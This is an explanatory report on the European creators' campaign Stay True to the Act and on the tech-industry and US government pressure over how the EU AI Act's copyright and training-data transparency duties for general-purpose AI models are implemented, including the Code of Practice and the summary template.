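# Stay True to the Act: European creators and the pressure from the tech industry and the United States on the EU's AI Act

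## What is Stay True to the Act, and what does it ask for?

Stay True to the Act is a campaign that organisations of European authors, performers, publishers and producers began in May 2025. It concerns how the European Commission, the EU's executive, is implementing the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The organisations say that the Act gave copyright owners a way to find out whether AI companies had used their works, and that the Commission has been weakening it through the detailed rules on how companies comply. During the same period, tech industry groups were asking the EU to pause the Act, and the US government was objecting to European digital rules.

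### The two duties in Article 53

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, other regulators had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Much of the Act sets rules according to the risk posed by a particular use of AI, but the part that matters to creators applies to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build them into their own products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its "provider".

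Article 53 sets out the duties of every provider of a GPAI model, two of which concern copyright. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (paragraph 1(c)). It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used to train the model (paragraph 1(d)), following a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the article's documentation requirements, but not from these two duties. The Commission's published text of *Article 53*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no change to either duty from the 2026 amendment of the Act.

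Publishers and AI companies can each find support in the Act's preamble for their view of how much detail is sufficient. Publishers can cite the part of Recital 107 that says the summary should help copyright holders and others to exercise and enforce their rights, for example by listing the main datasets. AI companies can cite the part that says it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due account of trade secrets.

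### The exception and the opt-out

The copyright policy has to cover, in particular, how the provider will identify and respect rights that owners have "reserved", a term from the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

Copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) makes an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for that purpose and keep the copy for as long as the analysis requires. The exception covers commercial uses too, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains.

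Owners can opt a work out of this general exception by expressly reserving their rights in it. For material on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable. This opt-out does not affect mining for scientific research, which has its own exception. Anyone else who wants to mine the work needs the owner's authorisation, and the AI Act's preamble confirms that this includes GPAI providers (*Recital 105*).

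If a newspaper puts a valid reservation on its website, an AI company that wants to train on its articles has to ask, and the newspaper can name a price or refuse. A newspaper that reserves nothing can expect neither a request nor a payment, provided that the exception covers AI training, which many rightsholders (all owners of copyright or related rights, including songwriters and record companies) do not accept. Even with a reservation, an AI company might copy the articles anyway, and the newspaper may never find out. Rightsholders are therefore interested in the public summary, because an opt-out is little use to them if they cannot tell whether anyone has honoured it.

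### The Code and the template

Article 53 states both duties in general terms, and two further documents fill them in.

The first is the Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, rightsholders and others, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). One of its three chapters covers the copyright policy. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and those that don't must show it some other way. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show that it meets the copyright duties by "alternative adequate means" (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

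The training-data template, by contrast, is compulsory for providers, who use it to publish their summaries. The AI Office drafted it itself, after a consultation in the summer of 2024 that drew over 430 responses and a later round with comments from 111 parties. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that the aim is to make training data more transparent, so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. The duty to publish took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duty, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

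In the spring of 2025 both documents were still drafts, and rightsholders could still hope to change them.

### From a joint statement to a campaign

Creators' organisations had been uneasy for some time. In October 2024, less than three months after the Act entered into force, a group of them sent the Commission an open letter demanding that the EU "meaningfully implement" it (Walfisz, 2024). Creators' organisations also took part in drafting the Code and commented on its first two versions. They liked the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, less than the earlier ones.

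On 28 March, 38 organisations published a joint statement against the third draft of the Code. IMPALA's *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025) includes the full text and the list of signatories. The organisations accused the drafters of setting the bar too low to help anyone enforce their rights, and concluded that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft." Fortune (2025) reported one complaint, that the draft required AI companies to honour only one kind of opt-out, robots.txt. Websites use this file to ask automated scrapers to stay away, but scrapers frequently ignore it.

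The campaign grew out of that statement. According to EVA, the association of visual artists' collecting societies and one of the 38, the same organisations then formed a task force, which developed the campaign around the hashtag #StayTrueToTheAct. The campaign targeted policymakers, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and people who already knew the subject. The first social media action took place on 20 May 2025.

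Some press coverage confuses the March statement with the later campaign. IPWatchdog's *European Musicians Object to Path of EU AI Act Implementation*, for example, attributes the statement to "Stay True to the Act", a name the organisations adopted only afterwards. The two are easy to confuse because the campaign reused the statement's language. When the Society of Audiovisual Authors, which represents the collecting societies of screenwriters and directors, announced that it was joining, it repeated almost word for word the March charge that the Commission's approach would undermine the Act, contravene EU law and ignore the legislator's intention (SAA, 2025).

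### May to September 2025

On the evening of 20 May the coalition presented its case at the European Parliament. Two MEPs, Brando Benifei of Italy and Michael McNamara of Ireland, hosted the event. Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, president of CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, warned against the "false idea" that creators' interests must give way in the rush towards AI. He said the aim should be to benefit both creators and the tech industry. Anne-Sylvie Bameule, who heads the French publisher Actes Sud, attacked "fake AI transparency as currently proposed by the European Commission". Both quotations come from *Creators and industry leaders rally for faithful implementation of AI regulation* (2025), by IFPI, the recording industry's international federation. Caroline Sutton, chief executive of STM, the trade association of academic publishers, moderated the panel. It also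 included a senior official of the Spanish culture ministry and the artists Kasia Lins, Marika and Amir, according to STM's *Stay True to the (AI) Act*.

An open letter with similar demands, separate from Stay True to the Act, was circulating the same week. It was addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The German initiative Creators for Europe United had just collected 10,000 signatures for it, Publishers Weekly reported in its coverage of the Parliament event.

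The campaign's second action came on 15 July, five days after the Commission received the final Code. IPWatchdog counted 31 musicians who posted videos asking the Commission to keep to the law. Justyna Steczkowska, Poland's entrant in that year's Eurovision Song Contest, asked for the right to know whether AI companies had trained on her work and the right to refuse. She wanted the Commission to carry out the law already passed, not to make a new one (IFPI's *European artists unite in powerful campaign urging policymakers* (2025)). The Portuguese songwriter Pedro Abrunhosa also called on the Commission to enforce an act "which has already been consensually approved".

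The line-up was less evenly European than the publicity suggests. *Portuguese artists launch European movement for more regulation of artificial Intelligence* (Rodrigues, 2025) counts 17 Portuguese among some 30 participants. It also credits IFPI with launching the campaign and notes that the Portuguese association Audiogest had joined it. The recording industry plausibly led the work on the videos, which featured only musicians. But a wider group started the campaign as a whole, and Complete Music Update's *EU is watering down AI protections say musicians* (2025) credits a consortium of trade groups with bringing even the musicians together.

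By September the Code and the template were final, so the request had to change. Denmark held the rotating presidency of the Council, the EU body in which national governments sit, and Danish rightsholders planned an action from 8 September until a conference on copyright and AI at the country's Ministry of Culture on 18 September. According to Rights Alliance's *The Danish EU Presidency should ensure that the EU AI Act provides* (2025), they wanted Danish politicians to press the Commission to revise both documents. Because the two texts belonged to the Commission's side of the process, the Council presidency could only urge a revision.

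The campaign has no known activity in 2026, though several of its members have kept working on the same subject under their own names.

### Who is behind it

Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy and copyright group, names six of the organisations that launched the campaign: IFPI for record companies, FIAPF for film producers, FEP for book publishers, GESAC for authors' societies, ECSA for composers and songwriters, and "EPC". It does not say whether "EPC" means the European Publishers Council or the European Producers Club, both of which were March signatories. SAA, EVA, STM, the independent music companies' association IMPALA and the screenwriters' federation FSE have published notices of support or participation.

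These bodies represent companies as well as individual artists. ECSA represents more than 30,000 composers and songwriters, and the March signatories also included unions of actors, musicians and journalists. But IFPI's roughly 8,000 members are in the recording business, and the European Publishers Council consists of 27 chairmen and chief executives of media groups. GESAC's societies collect for 1.2 million authors and also for music publishers. Of the five speakers IFPI quoted from the Parliament event, four run companies: Universal Music France, the media group DPG Media, Actes Sud, and the books division of Planeta.

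A novelist and her publisher want much the same thing on disclosure, but their interests may differ on money. Where a label or publisher holds the rights, an AI company would negotiate with that rights holder, and the artist's share of the fee would depend on the contract between the artist and the rights holder. The campaign addresses what AI companies owe to creators, but not how the fee is divided.

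### The three asks

The campaign's requests are short, and its members reproduce them in nearly identical form. script.ie's *Campaign on the AI Act* numbers them:

1. "Protect copyright and innovation". Creators must have rights "to keep control of how their work is used", and must receive payment for that use.
2. "Transparency". AI systems that draw on creative work "must be transparent and comply with existing copyright rules".
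3. "Growing together". EU policy should allow the market for creative work and the AI industry to prosper side by side.

Stay True to the Act puts three keywords above its demands: transparency, consent and remuneration. Only transparency has a clear counterpart in the AI Act, the summary of training content. Consent has a partial one, because the Act requires providers to respect an opt-out. They can use a work until its owner objects, which is a much weaker requirement than having to ask first.

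The campaign asks the Commission to stay true to the AI Act, but it also demands remuneration, which the Act does not require. Nothing in Article 53 obliges a provider to pay anyone for training data. Campaign members argue that transparency could lead to payment. After the Parliament event, Helen Smith, IMPALA's executive chair, called a high level of transparency a precondition for "fair and market-based licensing negotiations" with cooperative AI companies and for enforcement against the rest (IMPALA's *Creators and industry leaders rally for faithful implementation of AI regulation* (2025)). On this view, payment would come from licences, which rightsholders can hardly sell to companies whose copying they cannot detect. The third keyword in the campaign's materials is sometimes "remuneration" and sometimes "protection", as in the social media headline given in the Danish Artist Association's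 *Stay True to the Act*.

In 2026 some members sought payment more directly, through new legislation. The European Parliament adopted a report on generative AI and copyright that March. In *Plenary vote* (2026), GESAC welcomed the report's call for "targeted legislative action" and its support for appropriate remuneration. In April the screenwriters of FSE told a meeting at the Parliament that they wanted "a clear legislative timeline". The Greek site senariografoi.gr published their speech as *The FSE at the European Parliament in a meeting on AI* (2026).

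## What did the tech industry and the US government want changed?

Between early June and early July 2025, while creators were asking the Commission for stricter rules, business groups asked it three times to delay the AI Act. The requests are easy to confuse because all three used some version of the phrase "stop the clock", but they came from different groups and would have meant delays of different lengths.

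### Three requests for a delay

All three groups could point out that the Code of Practice, due by 2 May 2025 under the AI Act, was late. Kroet reports in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* that an AI Office official explained that the Commission had received requests to keep its consultations open for longer. When the three groups made their requests, companies had neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines on how to apply the duties for GPAI models. The Code appeared on 10 July, 23 days before those duties took effect, but the Commission had still not issued the guidelines.

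The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, backed a proposal that Poland was putting to EU telecommunications ministers. Writing for the Chamber on 6 June, Helzer and Torres (2025) argued that the AI Office was not fully operational, that national authorities were underdeveloped and that the Act was vague about the obligations for general-purpose AI. They also objected that the heaviest burdens fell on the developers of such AI, most of them American, whose products European businesses need. Their cost figures don't support that last point. The €300,000 to €400,000 they quote is an estimate of what a small firm might initially spend on a "high-risk" system (the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment), not on a copyright policy or a summary of training data.

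The ministers disagreed about a delay. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that the Czech deputy industry minister wanted two more years for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, while Spain's digital minister preferred "synchronizing our clocks" to a pause. Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, would not rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were late. But the Commission could not grant a delay by itself. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, noted that any change to the Act would have to go back through the legislative process.

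CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta. On 26 June, as EU heads of government met in Brussels, it issued a press release, CCIA's *AI Act* (2025), asking for a pause "until all missing elements are in place", with no end date, followed by a fair period in which to comply.

The length of the delay would have depended on which guidance the rules had to wait for. The Code and the guidelines for GPAI models were months late at most, so the copyright duties might have slipped by a few months if each set of rules had waited only for its own guidance. For high-risk systems, companies were waiting for technical standards, and nobody knew when those would arrive. If the whole Act had waited for the last standard, the delay could have run for years.

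The third request, made on 3 July by nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies, was for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, publishes their letter and a list of signatories that has since grown to 58. The list includes Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips, but not Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. Most of the signatories would mainly use other companies' models, but Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, whose companies develop their own, also signed.

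The executives complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" that kept European industries from using AI at the scale needed to compete globally. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025), said the executives were concerned about legal certainty and did not question the need for regulation. His reading is fair but incomplete, because they also wanted to use the two years for "further simplification of the new rules", so the duties that eventually took effect might have differed from those in the 2024 text.

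### What two years would have done to Article 53

The 3 July letter expressly covered GPAI models as well as high-risk systems. For new models, a two-year pause would have delayed both copyright duties from 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2027.

Providers of models already on the market had until that same day in August 2027 to publish their summaries. If that deadline had stayed the same, the summaries for old and new models would have been due together. If it had also moved by two years, rightsholders would have waited until August 2029 for the summaries for older models. The executives did not say which they meant, or what should happen to the AI Office's power to impose fines from August 2026.

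The 2019 copyright directive and its opt-out would have stayed in force during a pause, so the pause would not have made any copying legal. Rightsholders could still have gone to court, but with less information, because two years of new models could have appeared without a summary. The Commission publicly rejected a pause on 4 July, one day after the executives published their letter (IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*).

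### What industry wanted on copyright

None of the three requests for a delay mentioned copyright. Industry groups raised their objections about copyright in their comments on the Code and the training-data template. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), rightsholders wanted the Code to include strict technical measures on the use of protected works, while providers wanted more freedom.

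*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to parts of the code's second draft, of December 2024. It called the rules on third-party opt-outs unworkable, and said the duty to check datasets acquired from others was unclear and would expose companies to liability. It recommended requiring only "reasonable efforts" on both. It also warned that giving detailed information about training datasets in the template would reveal trade secrets and endanger the security of models.

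In May 2025 CCIA Europe, the Business Software Alliance and other associations asked for a lighter Code in a joint statement published by EuroISPA (2025), which represents internet service providers. They wanted the same "innovation-friendly approach" for the template. Creators began their campaign that month and asked for the opposite.

CCIA Europe was still dissatisfied when the final Code came out. In CCIA's *AI Act* (2025), this time a press release of 10 July, its policy manager Boniface de Champris said that the copyright section "has worsened". He named three additions that in his view went beyond the Act:

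- a mechanism for handling complaints, which gives rightsholders somewhere to take an objection
- requirements for search engines
- a process for developing new ways to opt out, which he called vague

The search-engine rule exists because companies such as Google both train AI models and run search engines. A newspaper might hesitate to opt out of AI training if it feared that its articles would then drop out of search results. According to Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, the rule requires developers to ensure that honouring an opt-out does not make the content harder to find through search. Bruegel also thinks the rule goes beyond EU copyright law, so CCIA had some independent support on this point.

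De Champris's other main argument was that companies that signed the Code would be worse off than those that didn't. This is less convincing because, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out, the Act binds non-signatories too. Signing is a disadvantage only if companies can show compliance more easily some other way.

Not everyone in the industry shared CCIA's view. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, welcomed better protection of trade secrets and the Code's reference to the text and data mining exception, according to Stieffatre's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. It still wanted more time to comply. Creators thought the Code was far too weak.

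### Who signed

The day after publication, Google, Meta and OpenAI were still studying the text. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had said in February that the company would not sign the draft as it then stood, and in July he refused the final version too. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it and Meta were the two prominent American developers that did not sign the copyright chapter.

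Several large companies accepted rules that their trade association had just condemned. Mistral signed within weeks of its chief executive's request for a two-year pause. The signatures suggest that these companies found the copyright rules tolerable. Beyond that, they are poor evidence of what the companies thought of the rules, because a company may sign a code it dislikes as the simplest way to satisfy a regulator.

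### Did large companies have privileged access to the drafting?

Two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of the Code at the end of April 2025, when the Code was in its third draft. They interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concluded that large tech companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the text.

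According to their evidence, model developers attended separate workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. The reported list of invitees included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said the AI Office never sent them the minutes, despite a commitment to do so. At the general meetings, these organisations could not unmute themselves to speak. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for the questions. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she began writing down the names she saw on the screen and looking them up later to find allies.

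Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels", according to Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with workshops for developers only. There was a practical case for such workshops, since these companies would have to carry out the Code and it would achieve little if they refused to sign. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could count as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the developers.

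It is harder to show that access changed the text. On copyright, Google and Microsoft had objected in their lobbying papers that the early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft replaced due diligence on third-party datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and a ban on infringing uses of a model with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. The unsigned paper in the German register had recommended the phrase "reasonable efforts". The drafters may have been responding to industry pressure or may have found the earlier wording impractical, and the sequence of drafts doesn't show which. If CCIA was right that the copyright section got worse for its members between the third draft and the final Code, the companies did not control the outcome.

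The investigators also looked at the three consultancies the Commission had hired to support the process: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several of the developers, and the Centre counted Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, but may be politically problematic. In June the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

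Researchers have since raised a similar concern about EU AI policy as a whole. In August 2026, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón published a peer-reviewed study comparing the Code with the Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. They argue that the EU is giving large technology companies a growing role in implementing the rules that govern them, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*.

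### The US government's objections

The US government criticised EU digital rules throughout this period, but mainly the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) rather than the AI Act. The DSA requires online platforms to act against illegal and harmful content. The DMA limits how the largest platforms, such as Google's search engine and Apple's app store, may treat competitors. Neither requires AI companies to disclose their training data. Among the main US moves from February 2025 to July 2026, only a letter of April 2025 was clearly directed at the AI Act.

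At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". CBS News quoted him as saying that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its tech companies. Reports differ on whether he named the AI Act. IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* lists the DSA and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as his examples. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) adds the AI Act, but it paraphrases him on this point. The widely quoted passages concern the other two laws.

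Some European lawmakers already suspected that this pressure was affecting the Code. Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament and later co-hosted the creators' event there, told Fortune in March that he thought the United States was applying pressure. He considered it naive to hope that concessions would satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough". He and the other lawmakers objected to how the third draft treated discrimination and threats to democracy, not to its copyright chapter.

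The letter came from the US Mission to the EU, the American government's embassy to the bloc. It went to the Commission and several European governments, and argued against adopting the Code in its current form. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) first reported the letter on 26 April. Someone who knew its contents told Bloomberg that the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and also criticised the AI Act as a whole. The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a fuller version of Bloomberg's story, reports that the Mission also asked the EU to pause all implementation of the Act unless it addressed American concerns.

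The letter is not public, and nobody has reported whether the Mission complained specifically about copyright. But the Code contained copyright rules, so a successful objection would have affected creators. Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received the letter. A few days later Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that the Commission was standing by the Code. The companies kept taking part. The AI Office official who spoke to Euronews in May described the American companies as "very proactive" and saw no change in their attitude since Trump took office.

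### Trade talks and tariff threats

That summer the dispute moved into trade negotiations. On 21 August 2025 the EU and the United States set out the terms of a trade deal, in which they committed to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) doesn't define these barriers, but it contains two concrete commitments. The EU will not introduce network usage fees, which would have made large online platforms pay telecoms operators for traffic, and neither side will charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

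The statement does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA. The omission is probably significant, because the EU made promises about other laws by name, including its deforestation regulation and its directive on corporate sustainability due diligence. EU officials wanted to keep the digital laws out of the talks and the Americans wanted them in, which helped delay the statement, according to Brussels Signal's *Addressing DMA and DSA issues would aid EU and US* (2025). The outlet also noted that the statement's vague wording could let US officials challenge other digital rules later, including the AI Act. CCIA (2025) welcomed the statement as an initial step and urged both governments to deal with the remaining barriers.

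Four days later Trump threatened countries that discriminated against US technology with "substantial" tariffs and limits on American chip exports. He complained of "Digital Taxes, Digital Services Legislation, and Digital Markets Regulations", possibly a reference to the DSA and DMA (Butler, 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). He did not mention the AI Act, but he also warned all countries with digital "Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" (Washington Examiner, *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*), a phrase broad enough to include it. The Commission replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US*).

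Later threats followed the same pattern. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative, the official in charge of American trade policy, named European companies that could face retaliation, including SAP and Siemens (TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax*). In April 2026 the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress that he hoped for "outcomes" from the EU on digital regulation, The Korea Times (2026) reported. He also said that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever", as quoted in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours a tougher line. Trump also threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new digital services taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

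*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the DMA and DSA under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government investigate unfair foreign trade practices and retaliate with tariffs. Two days later the EU fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in its search engine and app store. Trump, who complained about fines on US tech companies, announced an investigation the next day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) reported that by 27 July the Trade Representative had not taken the formal steps or defined the scope. The investigation could remain limited to the Google case or extend to the whole DMA or other EU digital rules.

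## How did creators argue for copyright transparency, and do the arguments hold?

Creators' organisations said very little in public about Washington or about the requests for a delay. They directed their complaint at Brussels.

### Whom do the creators blame?

On its website, the campaign warns that AI developers are taking artists' music without consent, and blames the EU for letting them by "watering down the legislation - failing to hold AI companies to account" (quoted in Complete Music Update, July 2025). EVA, a campaign member, specifically blames the Commission's approach to AI and the drafting of the Code. In IFPI's *European artists unite in powerful campaign* (2025), artists including the Spanish singer-songwriter Álex Ubago urge the Commission to "remain faithful to the law". Christian van Thillo, executive chairman of DPG Media, blamed the companies themselves, saying at the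 campaign's event in May that "Big tech built empires by ignoring copyright and privacy rules" (Publishers Weekly).

Neither these texts nor the rightsholders' coalition's joint statements of March and July 2025 mention the US government or a pause. Meyer (2025) mentioned "heavy lobbying and political pressure from the U.S." in his article on the March statement, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan*, but that was his own observation.

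Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP and ally of the creators, explicitly linked their concerns to US pressure. He co-hosted the May event and co-chairs the Parliament's working group on implementing the AI Act. In a June 2025 opinion article for The Irish Times, *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI*, he wrote that some people in Brussels acknowledged "behind closed doors" that US pressure had complicated work on the Code. He connected Poland's proposal for a pause with a fear of trade disputes, and added that Europe's creative sectors felt "increasingly abandoned". He doesn't name his sources or claim that US pressure weakened any copyright rule. The claim that it reduced transparency for creators is therefore an inference, based mostly on timing.

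In the spring of 2025, the creators and the US government both opposed adopting the Code as it stood, but for opposite reasons. IMPALA and the other March signatories wrote that the third draft "should not be approved without substantial improvements", and the US Mission argued against adoption a month later. Without a Code, Article 53 would still have taken effect in August, which suited the creators, but the Mission also wanted the EU to pause the Act itself.

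In a letter of 9 July 2025, more than 50 civil society groups opposed the requests for a delay because they wanted AI companies to be accountable. The EU could satisfy them on that point by keeping the original dates. Creators also needed the summaries that companies must publish to be useful, and keeping the dates would not guarantee that.

### Does the law settle the matter?

The campaign mainly argues that legislators finished the Act in 2024 and the Commission only has to carry it out. Anne-Sylvie Bameule of Actes Sud said in May that it was "time for the Commission to do what the law says". A separate coalition, Creativity Works!, made the same charge on 12 May in *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (2025), accusing the Commission of failing to respect "both the spirit and the substance of the Act". The coalition includes several of the campaign's members, such as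 the book publishers' federation FEP, but also the Premier League and the Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios.

This is a good argument against dropping the duties, but a weaker one about how much companies must disclose. Article 53 requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary and leaves the AI Office to design the form. The main guidance is in Recital 107, reproduced in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Both sides can cite its sentence saying that the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" enforce their rights, but with due regard for trade secrets and without technical detail. For sources other than the main datasets, the recital suggests only "a narrative explanation".

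Recital 108 limits what the AI Office has to check. The Commission cites it in the notice and explains that the Office will supervise the summaries "without performing a work-by-work assessment". A songwriter therefore can't ask the Office to find out whether a company trained on her song, but the company still has to obey copyright law, and she can still go to court.

On 30 July, after the Code and the template were final, 40 organisations, nearly all of them March signatories, rejected both. In the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), they wrote that the copyright duties were meant to help "holders of copyright and related rights" enforce those rights. They presented this purpose as a quotation, but Recital 107 names copyright holders only as one example of "parties with legitimate interests". They also left out the recital's reference to trade secrets and called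 rightsholders the "primary beneficiaries" of the provisions, a status the recital doesn't give them.

McNamara reports that the Commission also said it is bound by existing copyright law, and that the AI Act cannot go beyond the 2019 directive. That is a fair answer to the demand for payment. It also answers the March signatories' wish that AI companies "seek prior authorisation", since under the text and data mining exception they need it only for works whose owners have opted out. But it doesn't answer the demand for disclosure, because the AI Act itself created that duty. McNamara's account of the Commission's position is also incomplete, because he describes only the exception for scientific research, not the general one that commercial developers rely on.

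### Did the Code get weaker?

The creators were right about some of the changes between drafts. Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that signed the Code would have committed to publishing a summary of their copyright policy. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), the chair and vice-chair of the copyright group, removed that commitment in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which says only that signatories "are encouraged" to publish a summary. The final Code has the same wording. IPWatchdog describes the lost commitment as one to keep a detailed policy up to date, but signatories must still do that.

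Creators also lost a proposed safeguard on datasets that a company gets from someone else. The second draft of the Code required signatories to investigate the copyright status of such datasets, if necessary by examining random samples. The third asked them only to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the original collector had obeyed robots.txt. The March signatories protested that this "waters down" the duty, and the final Code then dropped the duty. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair said all categories of stakeholders had criticised it. Copyright law still applies to this material, but the Code's signatories have not promised to check it.

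On other points the final Code is stronger than the third draft:

- **Opt-outs other than robots.txt.** The third draft required only "best efforts" to respect them. The final Code requires signatories to comply with any machine-readable method that a standards body has adopted, or that rightsholders widely use and the parties have agreed on in EU-level talks. Musicians need this more than newspapers do, since robots.txt works website by website and their songs are mostly on platforms they don't control.
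- **Piracy sites.** "Reasonable efforts" to avoid them became a firm commitment to exclude sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers.
- **Complaints.** The March signatories called the complaints procedure "an empty gesture" because companies did not have to resolve anything. Signatories must now deal with complaints within a reasonable time. But a rightsholder can complain only that a company broke the Code, whereas the second draft covered complaints about the unauthorised use of a particular work.

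The two sides also disagree about whether companies must disclose how they treat opt-outs. The second draft required companies to publish the names of their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The third still required "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain this information, so the coalition exaggerated in March when it claimed that the third draft "removes entirely" any such disclosure requirement. The final Code again requires companies to publish the information, and to notify rightsholders automatically when it changes. This contradicts the conclusion of COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and users' rights, that the final version left behind "all public disclosure commitments".

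The Commission told Meyer in March that the Code was a compromise. The July coalition denied that the compromise was balanced, while CCIA complained of a "disproportionate burden" on AI companies. Bruegel's *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU’s artificial intelligence copyright* (2025) had already called the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright". Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that a text is fair, since each side could hope to gain by complaining.

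### What must a company disclose?

The Code deals with the copyright policy. Most of what creators hoped to learn about training data depends on the template, which has these parts:

| Part of the form | What the company discloses |
|---|---|
| General information | Company, model and release date; types of data (text, images, audio, video), each with one of three broad size ranges; kinds of content; languages; latest date of collection |
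| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the others |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content (for smaller firms, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer) |
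| User data | Whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and which services |
| AI-generated data | Whether it used any, and which models produced it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of material it digitised itself |
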